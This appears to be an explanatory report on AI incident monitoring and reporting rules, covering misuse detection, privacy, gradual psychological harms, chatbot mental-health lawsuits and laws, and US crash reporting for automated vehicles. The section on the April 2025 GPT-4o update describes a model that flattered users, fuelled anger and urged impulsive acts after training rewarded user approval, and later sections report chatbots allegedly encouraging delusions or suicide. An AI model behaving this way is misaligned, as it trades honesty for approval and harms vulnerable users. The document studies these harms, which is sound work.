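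What AI companies detect also depends partly on chance. OpenAI began investigating one scam network in Cambodia after a tip from Meta. The scammers mostly used OpenAI's models to translate short messages between Urdu and English. Such requests look innocent unless someone knows who is sending them, so OpenAI might not have noticed the network without the tip. The victims' losses happened on messaging apps and through payment systems that OpenAI can't see.

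OpenAI is often candid about these limits. In its report on another Cambodian network, it concedes that it cannot determine the circumstances of everyone involved, some of whom may be victims of trafficking. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) says that an elaborate operation built around a fake think tank seems to have reached relatively few people. Such reports help other companies recognise the methods they describe, but they cannot show whether misuse is rising, because a company that hires more investigators will have more cases to report.

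### Privacy and wider monitoring

The main argument against wider monitoring is that a company has to examine everyone's conversations to find a few dangerous people. In the base-rate example, reviewers would read private messages from about 100,000 harmless users to find 99 real threats. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and worst thoughts. Someone who has violent fantasies may stop talking about them for fear of a police visit, and so lose a chance to get help.

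Companies can also use stored conversations for other purposes. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reports from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, including sensitive personal details, to improve OpenAI's models. This is separate from abuse review, though the difference may not matter to a user who has typed something private. Governments also made 146 requests for the content of OpenAI users' conversations in the first half of 2026, up from 75 in OpenAI's report for the previous six months. Requests for other account data rose from 224 to 620.

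Tech Policy Press warns that people have long used child safety as a reason to weaken privacy protections, though it also doubts that the two always conflict. Private Safety Processing is one attempt to provide both. So far, OpenAI offers it only to approved business customers, who can keep their text under their own encryption keys, an option that teenagers using ChatGPT don't have.

Defenders of monitoring reply that companies can limit who reads the data and how long they keep it, as Anthropic does with its access log and 30-day deletion. Companies can also refuse some government demands. OpenAI received ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one.

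Privacy is also a weaker objection to lowering the threshold for police referrals than to monitoring more conversations. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's software had already scanned the messages and its staff had read them. Telling the police would have exposed one more person's conversations to the authorities, without requiring the company to read anyone else's. A lower threshold would still harm some innocent people, so a company that adopts one should track and publish how many of its referrals turn out to be mistaken. Those counts would reveal nothing about any individual user.

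## Gradual, psychological and widely spread harms

Most incident definitions are written as if harm happens at a particular time, to someone an investigator could identify. This works well for a car crash or a fraudulent payment but poorly for a user who becomes more isolated over six months of conversations with a chatbot, because no single conversation caused the harm.

### Harm without a clear event

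The AI Incident Database can include harm that builds up gradually. Atherton and McGregor list repeated harmful interaction and psychological injury among the factors that can make a bad chatbot answer an incident. For an ongoing episode, editors use the date when harm first occurred, if a source documents it. But people seldom notice the day a habit became harmful, so the recorded date is likely to be that of a death, a hospital admission or a lawsuit. People who got worse without any of these events will rarely appear in the database.

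When a system slightly harms very many people, each harm can be too small to qualify as an incident. The guide's rule that widespread annoyance is not an incident is reasonable for service outages. But if a faulty pricing system overcharged ten million customers by $2 each, they would lose $20 million in total, and a single theft of that size would easily qualify. Editors can record recurring overcharging if a source identifies a bounded deployment and traceable transactions, but there is nothing comparable to trace when a chatbot gives a million people slightly worse advice about their marriages.

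Some harms are visible only in statistics. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) cites a study that found Google's advertising system showed ads for criminal record checks significantly more often on searches for Black-identifying names than for white-identifying ones. Under the database's current rule on aggregate claims, such a disparity is classified as an issue, not an incident, until editors can identify the incidents behind it. They often never can, because people who saw these ads could not tell whether the name had made a difference.

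Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, gives two more examples of harms that rarely occur as individual incidents: the effect of AI companions on human relationships and the effect of overreliance on AI in education. Her study used records from the AI Incident Database, so she left both out.

### Tangible and intangible harm

Hoffmann and Frase wrote their framework for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) after its researchers had spent a year labelling about 100 incidents. The framework divides harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is material, so other people can verify it. Examples are a broken arm, a damaged car and lost income. Intangible harm, such as psychological harm or a loss of trust, can't be observed directly. If a child watches a violent video, a bystander may see tears, but the video could also harm a child who doesn't cry.

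The labellers agreed most often about deaths and less often about intangible harm. One of their cases was a Scottish football club's automatic camera, which kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that a disappointment, while others might say it distressed the fans or the referee.

CSET's version of the framework for the AI Incident Database is better suited to group harms than a strict event test is. Tangible harm must affect a specific victim who could be identified, but intangible harm need only affect a group that can be described, such as people with Black-identifying names.

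But that version records only three kinds of intangible harm: detrimental content, differential treatment, and harm to rights or democratic norms. Hoffmann and Frase chose them because they were common in the database, interested policymakers and were relatively easy to assess. They left psychological harm for a possible later edition. A chatbot user's breakdown would therefore count as tangible harm only if it led to something like an injury or a medical bill.

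They also postponed measures of a harm's severity and spread. The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* has since built a severity scale on CSET's categories, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The scale scores incidents one at a time, so it still can't capture harms that never became incidents.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please its users at the expense of honest or useful answers. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see the problem. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24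 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The cause seems to have been a change in training. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

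Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.9 on users' ratings.

| Weight of main signal and user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.60 | 0.75 |

With the second set of weights, training favours flattery, although nobody decided that it should.

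None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and the results of general behavior tests looked good. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but this was weak evidence because the update had trained the model partly on users' approval, which the trial also measured. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway and later said this was "the wrong call".

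OpenAI then added sycophancy to its release tests and promised to treat problems such as deception and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression rather than a score. It also planned to let some volunteers try some models early and to announce even subtle updates.

The episode's exact start and end dates are those of a software version. Nobody knows how many people made a bad decision that week because ChatGPT encouraged them. OpenAI found the problem by monitoring early use and user feedback, and no incident definition required it to tell anyone.

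### Chatbot use and mental distress

Individual tragedies first brought the wider problem to public attention. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with one of them. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed in January 2026 to settle her suit and several others, so no jury will decide what caused the deaths. In June 2025, the New York Times described people who had developed delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT.

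In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in his conversations, about six times as often as he did. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Raine died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so the update cannot explain his death.

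These cases show how a conversation can go wrong but don't measure how often that happens. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the percentage of users who showed signs of a crisis. OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, as Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis*. The last column of the table applies OpenAI's percentages to that figure, as does The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

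| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, because one person can show several signs.

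To produce these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of each kind of conversation, checked them with clinicians and looked for matches in real use. It accepted some false alarms to catch more real cases, so the base-rate problem applies here too. If the system wrongly flagged 0.05% of users for suicidal intent, a third of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. OpenAI also warns that later figures may not be comparable, so an apparent improvement could come from a new definition.

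A weekly figure is also of little use for measuring gradual harm. If 1.2 million people showed suicidal intent every week, the total for a year could range from 1.2 million, if they were always the same people, to about 62 million, if they were always different. The first case would be more worrying for anyone studying long-term reliance.

The estimates measure distress, not harm that ChatGPT caused. Some of these people may have been in crisis before they opened the app, and the conversation may have helped them.

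OpenAI already tested new models for their handling of suicide and self-harm, and it has now added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests. Its automated scoring rated an updated GPT-5 as behaving as intended in 97% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50% for the previous version. Such answers are hard to judge even for experts, and clinicians who rated the same responses agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

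### What the laws cover

The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would rarely apply. A suicide is reportable only if it fits one of their four categories, such as the developer losing control of its model. A lawyer could argue that a chatbot which encourages suicide despite its training is out of control, though that stretches the term. Even 1,000 separate suicides would not meet the threshold for catastrophic risk, because the deaths must come from a single incident.

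The EU AI Act is more promising because "serious harm to a person's health" can include mental illness. The Code of Practice refers to both mental and physical health. If a user went to hospital with psychosis after a chatbot had assured them for weeks that their delusions were real, the provider might have to report the case within 15 days. But the provider would first have to learn of the hospital stay and find it reasonably likely that its model had contributed.

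The California Legislature addressed the problem in *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which Governor Newsom signed that October. The law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user’s social needs". It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, as well as certain game characters and voice assistants. Operators must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

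From July 2027, operators must report once a year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made in the previous calendar year. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data. Unlike an incident report, this count requires no date, victim or proof of cause.

Referral counts are easy to misread, though, because a company will report more referrals if it detects more people in crisis or if its chatbot upsets more people. The law also limits the reports to the referral count and the company's protocols, so they can't include the number of users, which readers would need to calculate a rate.

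An earlier version of the bill would have required separate counts of how often the operator detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot brought up the subject itself, according to an analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 243*. The July 2025 version also included regular independent audits, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*. The final law has neither. If the figures in the Raine case are right, the count in the final law would leave out ChatGPT's 1,275 mentions of suicide but could include its 100 or so appeals to seek help, provided they named a crisis service.

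A second California law, SB 1119, goes further for children. Newsom signed the law, named after Adam Raine, on September 10, 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that it limits the time minors can spend with chatbots and requires operators to alert parents to a threat of self-harm. Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors, according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026).

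The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) analyses the bill as it stood in June. That version covered severe psychological harm and banned "excessively sycophantic" responses to children. It would also have let outsiders report incidents to operators and read other people's reports. According to a California State Senate press release, the bill requires an incident reporting mechanism overseen by the attorney general.

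The definition of a companion product matters because a law limited to apps sold as companions would miss ChatGPT, which is a general assistant and the product behind OpenAI's estimates. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies are trying to write state chatbot rules in ways that exempt some of their key products.

State attorneys general have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026 and eight other states followed on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, even though the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". A claim that a company misled the public depends largely on what it said and knew, so the states may not have to prove that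 ChatGPT caused any particular death.

### Proving cause in one case and in a population

Companies can reasonably object that nobody can show that a chatbot caused a particular suicide or psychotic episode. People in distress may seek out chatbots, and some suicides and psychotic episodes are certain among so many users. About nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect on them.

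But a harm can be impossible to prove in any one case and still be very large. Suppose chatbot use raised the risk of suicide by 5% (an invented figure). That would mean 3,600 additional deaths a year. Epidemiologists calculate the share of deaths due to an exposure from the relative risk, RR, which is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it:

(RR − 1) / RR = 0.05 / 1.05 ≈ 4.8%

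Without other evidence, each death would have a 95% chance of having happened anyway, so it would fail the AI Incident Database's but-for test. An editor who applied the test correctly to all 75,600 deaths would record none of them. By this reasoning alone, a death would pass the test only if chatbot use more than doubled the risk.

Transcripts can make an individual case much stronger, for example by showing that a chatbot discouraged someone from telling their parents. They also help engineers see what failed. For other purposes, researchers need methods that compare groups.

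Surveys are the simplest option, but they cannot easily show whether chatbots make people unwell or unwell people use chatbots more. They are also too small to measure rare events, since a survey of 10,000 ChatGPT users would include only about 15 who showed suicidal intent in a given week.

The Assembly committee cites a Stanford study in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than people did. In its experiments, even one conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. This is good evidence of a small effect on many people, though it doesn't show that the effect lasts.

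AI companies could deal with both problems, because they already try out new versions on randomly chosen users. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in suicidal intent from 0.15% to 0.165% of users, a company would need about 1.1 million people in each group:

16 × 0.0015 × 0.9985 / 0.00015² ≈ 1.1 million

That is far larger than most academic studies, but both groups together would make up only about 0.3% of ChatGPT's weekly users. The company could compare the groups using automated counts, without staff reading anyone's messages. It would still have to check whether a rise meant more distress or only that people had become more willing to talk about it. A trial lasting a few days would also miss harm that takes months to develop, so some users would have to stay on the older version for much longer.

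## How US crash reporting for automated vehicles was widened and narrowed

Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving under its Standing General Order. The order is probably the longest-running national reporting requirement written specifically for AI systems. NHTSA has amended it three times.

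The order widened what companies had to report. Before 2021, NHTSA relied mainly on quarterly "early warning" reports from manufacturers. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, those reports did not identify vehicles with automated systems, and a manufacturer had to report a death only if someone outside the company alleged a defect.

### What triggers a report

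The order covers two groups of systems, Level 2 and Levels 3 to 5. A Level 2 system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must stay fully engaged. Systems at Levels 3 to 5, which include robotaxis, can do all the driving in at least some conditions. The order excludes Level 1 systems, which control either steering or speed.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies to crashes on publicly accessible US roads if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of the crash. The outcome of the crash determines whether and how soon the company must report it.

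| Outcome | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user" | 5 days | 5 days |
| An air bag deploys | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Not reportable | 5 days |
| Property damage probably exceeds $1,000 | Not reportable | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Not reportable | 15th of the next month |

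The 30-second rule bases reporting on when the system was in use, not on whether it caused the crash. A car travelling at 65 miles an hour covers more than half a mile in that time, so the order includes some crashes in which the system played no part. NHTSA keeps the long window because control takes time to pass between car and driver, and drivers can be confused about whether they or the car is driving. The window also prevents a company from avoiding a report when its system switches off just before impact.

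A crash must involve a physical impact, but the automated vehicle does not have to hit anything. For example, when a robotaxi brakes suddenly and a van behind it swerves into a cyclist, the crash is reportable if someone alleges that the braking contributed.

The reporting deadline starts when the company has "notice" of a crash, which can come from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit. The company must report even if it has not verified the allegation. Reports therefore arrive early, while evidence is fresh, but some will be incomplete or wrong.

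Only companies that NHTSA has named and served with the order have to report. In May 2026 there were 106, including carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers. Drivers and owners have no duty to report. The order covers prototypes, so it includes tests on public roads, whereas many other AI incident monitors exclude testing. A company that fails to report fully and truthfully faces a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

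### Three amendments

The original order gave companies 24 hours to report crashes that caused death or serious injury, as FleetOwner reported in June 2021. The first amendment, that August, only moved reporting to a web-based form, without substantively changing what companies had to report (NHTSA, 2021).

The second amendment, in April 2023, extended the order to April 2026. It gave companies one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user, and required an update on the tenth day. Companies had five days if a crash was reportable only because an air bag deployed or a vehicle was towed.

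Early in the Trump administration, some people speculated that NHTSA would repeal the order, according to Sidley Austin's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Instead, NHTSA issued a third amendment in April 2025, which took effect on June 16 and eased several requirements.

| Change in June 2025 | NHTSA's reason |
|---|---|
| Five days instead of one for the most serious crashes | Staff had to be available on weekends and holidays, but NHTSA often did not follow up for several days |
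| Level 2 crashes no longer reportable because of towing alone | To focus on reports that had most informed its safety reviews |
| Crashes at Levels 3 to 5 with little damage no longer reportable if another vehicle hit the automated one | Minor collisions are less likely to provide useful information |
| One report per crash, unless companies have different information | Duplicates added little and sometimes caused confusion |
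| No monthly report if there is nothing to report | To reduce paperwork |

Some of these changes only reduced paperwork. NHTSA loses little if only one report comes in, rather than two, when a carmaker and a software supplier were both describing the same crash. The changes to towing and minor damage, however, removed some crashes from the record entirely. For example, if a Level 2 system steers a car into a barrier and wrecks a wheel, the crash no longer has to be reported unless someone goes to hospital or an air bag deploys.

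The minor-damage exclusion could hide software faults. NHTSA designed it to filter out crashes in which someone drove into a stationary automated vehicle, but it also removes those in which a robotaxi brakes hard for no reason and the car behind taps its bumper. Fifty such collisions in a month might reveal a software fault, even if each one is trivial. NHTSA acknowledges that automated technology can contribute to a crash even when the vehicle is stationary, and relies on complaints, news coverage and reports of more severe cases to find such problems.

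NHTSA has not published a simple count of how many reports the 2025 changes eliminated, but it estimates that companies will spend about 19,208 hours a year complying with the order, down 39% from 31,319 under the previous version. Part of the saving comes from dropping duplicate and empty reports, so it doesn't mean that 39% of crashes are no longer reported.

NHTSA now expects 9,574 reports a year:

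- 3,704 first reports of Level 2 crashes
- 5,425 first reports of crashes at Levels 3 to 5, just over half of them due within five days
- 445 updates

The cost is modest. NHTSA estimates that reporting companies spend about $2.4 million a year on labour, or roughly $22,000 each, and that its own initial review of the reports costs about $700,000.

### The Cruise crash

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked but hit her, and she fell underneath. It stopped, failed to detect her under the car, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

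The crash was clearly in scope, and Cruise filed its report on time. The form required a written account of what happened before, during and after the crash, but Cruise left out the dragging and the fact that the car had moved again after its first stop.

Cruise employees had also omitted the dragging when they described the crash to NHTSA by videoconference that morning. They tried to show a video, but technical difficulties kept the part with the dragging from playing, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Later that day, Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the full video. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a settlement with the company, notes that this was before Cruise submitted the written report.

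Cruise also left the dragging out of its ten-day update, and first described it in a report on November 3. SFist (2024) reported that NHTSA had discovered the omission by watching video it had requested from Cruise. The written record was wrong for a month, although NHTSA had had the evidence since the day after the crash. The order does not require companies to submit video, so NHTSA might not have noticed the omission if it had relied on the reports alone.

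Several authorities penalised Cruise:

- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty in September 2024.
- Federal prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record to influence an investigation. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility, agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement.
- The California Public Utilities Commission reached a $112,500 settlement over allegations of a cover-up, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

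The commercial consequences were much larger. California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked Cruise's licence, and the company suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars (Fortune, 2024). Cruise has since ceased operations.

Cruise also reviewed its earlier reports and added details to four of them. Those crashes happened at low speed and caused no severe injuries, but the missing details concerned how the driving system had behaved, which is the information the order is meant to collect.

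Changing the order's triggers would not have fixed these reports, because a company can correctly fill in the boxes for a hospital visit or a struck pedestrian and still omit the most important event from the free-text account. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep parts of that account confidential, so the public may not learn the main fact even when the regulator knows it.

Some people who commented on the order in 2026 wanted the reports to be independently verified. NHTSA refused in its May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), because verification would delay the reports and the agency can investigate further when it needs to. This is reasonable for a first alert. But requiring companies to attach any available video of a serious crash would take little time and help the regulator check their account.

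### Why the counts are not crash rates

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but companies don't have to state how many vehicles they have or how far they drive. Nor do they have to look for crashes. The number of reports from a company depends on three things:

reports = miles driven × reportable crashes per mile × share of those crashes the company learns about

Only the number of reports is public, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from it.

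| | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable crashes | 100 | 200 |
| Share the maker learns about | 95% | 30% |
| Reports | 95 | 60 |

If maker A's cars automatically send it data after a crash and maker B's do not, maker A can appear more dangerous even if maker B's system crashes twice as often. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns readers about this problem. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and a manufacturer without a remote data link may never hear of a crash unless the owner complains. Even then, the owner might not mention that the system was on.

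Ford learned of a fatal San Antonio crash involving its BlueCruise system from a social media post two weeks later. It learned of another, in Philadelphia, when federal investigators contacted it a month after the crash. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites these findings by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA. Ford had a system for collecting data remotely from its cars, but had not designed it to send crash data.

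Consumer Reports wants any company that can monitor its vehicles to be required to identify crashes. NHTSA kept the existing definition of notice, which covers information from many sources but doesn't require a company to look for it. Robotaxi companies usually monitor their fleets closely, so for them the missing mileage data is the bigger obstacle to comparison.

Safety researchers and carmakers both see the lack of mileage data as a weakness. IIHS, a safety research institute funded by insurers, asked NHTSA to require standardised mileage reports. Auto Innovators, which represents carmakers, told NHTSA that the data has limited use without such context. Collecting mileage is feasible. MITRE (2025) studied driver assistance using mileage figures pooled from several manufacturers in a voluntary programme, and its results were consistent with earlier research.

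NHTSA replied that the order is an early-warning system, not a scorecard, and that the agency can request mileage when it investigates a company. It had already required Cruise to report mileage by zip code, along with traffic violations and software updates. But the public needs mileage for every company to compare them, and an investigation provides it only for the company under investigation.

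### Events without an impact and altered software

NHTSA also rejected calls to add near misses, because they would increase the reporting burden. The increase could be considerable. According to NHTSA, Cruise identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians during the agency's defect investigation of the company, and only five involved a collision. A regulator could learn a lot from the other 1,108, but a general duty to report conflicts would require a clear definition of the term and probably many more reviewers.

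A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance could lead to a patient's death without touching anything, and the order would not require a report. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the head of NHTSA told self-driving car companies to address a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles.

The order has worked better for altered software. Comma.ai sells a device that drivers can fit to their own cars, which runs its open-source driver assistance software, openpilot. In September 2026, NHTSA began investigating about 30,000 of these devices after five crashes, two of which killed three people in total. It learned of the crashes through reports under the order, a consumer complaint and contact with police (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed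 3*).

One of the fatal crashes apparently involved FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by outsiders. IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that a Toyota hit a stopped police car in Louisiana in February, killing two passengers. Comma.ai still filed a report, saying the device seemed to be running third-party software. The order covers any vehicle fitted with a named company's equipment, so changing the software did not end comma.ai's duty to report. The developer of an open-weight language model usually has no comparable link to a modified copy, because it doesn't supply the computer that runs it.

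Even so, the public record of these crashes is incomplete. Lambert found only four of the five reports in NHTSA's published data. The missing report is presumably about the other fatal crash.

### Changing the scope without a new law

NHTSA can revise the order itself because federal law allows it to "require, by general or special order, any person to file reports". It could therefore drop the one-day deadline once it found that it rarely acted on reports that quickly. In California, by contrast, only the legislature can change which AI incidents frontier developers must report.

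NHTSA still needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to collect the information. NHTSA (2021) requested emergency approval on the day it issued the original order and received it the next day, for six months. Longer approvals require public comment. NHTSA invited comments on the 2025 version in March 2026, almost nine months after the changes took effect. It received 14, four of them from one person, and in May it decided to keep the order as it was. Comments on earlier versions had influenced the 2025 changes, but the 2026 consultation gave people little chance to alter a decision already in force.

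Past experience can also mislead a regulator about which reports to stop requiring. NHTSA can see which past reports led to investigations, but once it stops receiving a type of report, it can't tell whether that type has become more useful. For example, new software could make minor rear-end collisions an important warning sign after NHTSA has stopped receiving reports of most of them. One remedy would be to keep collecting a small random sample of the excluded crashes.

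Because the reporting duty rests on an order, NHTSA can withdraw it as well as revise it quickly. The current version expires in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it. While the 2023 version was in force, NHTSA announced plans to make the duty permanent through a formal regulation, according to Mondaq. Sidley Austin notes that the regulation may also expand the duty's scope. NHTSA was still planning it in May 2026. A regulation would be harder for a future administration to abandon, but it would also be slower to change. NHTSA would normally have to propose any change and take comments first, so adding events such as blocked ambulances would take longer.
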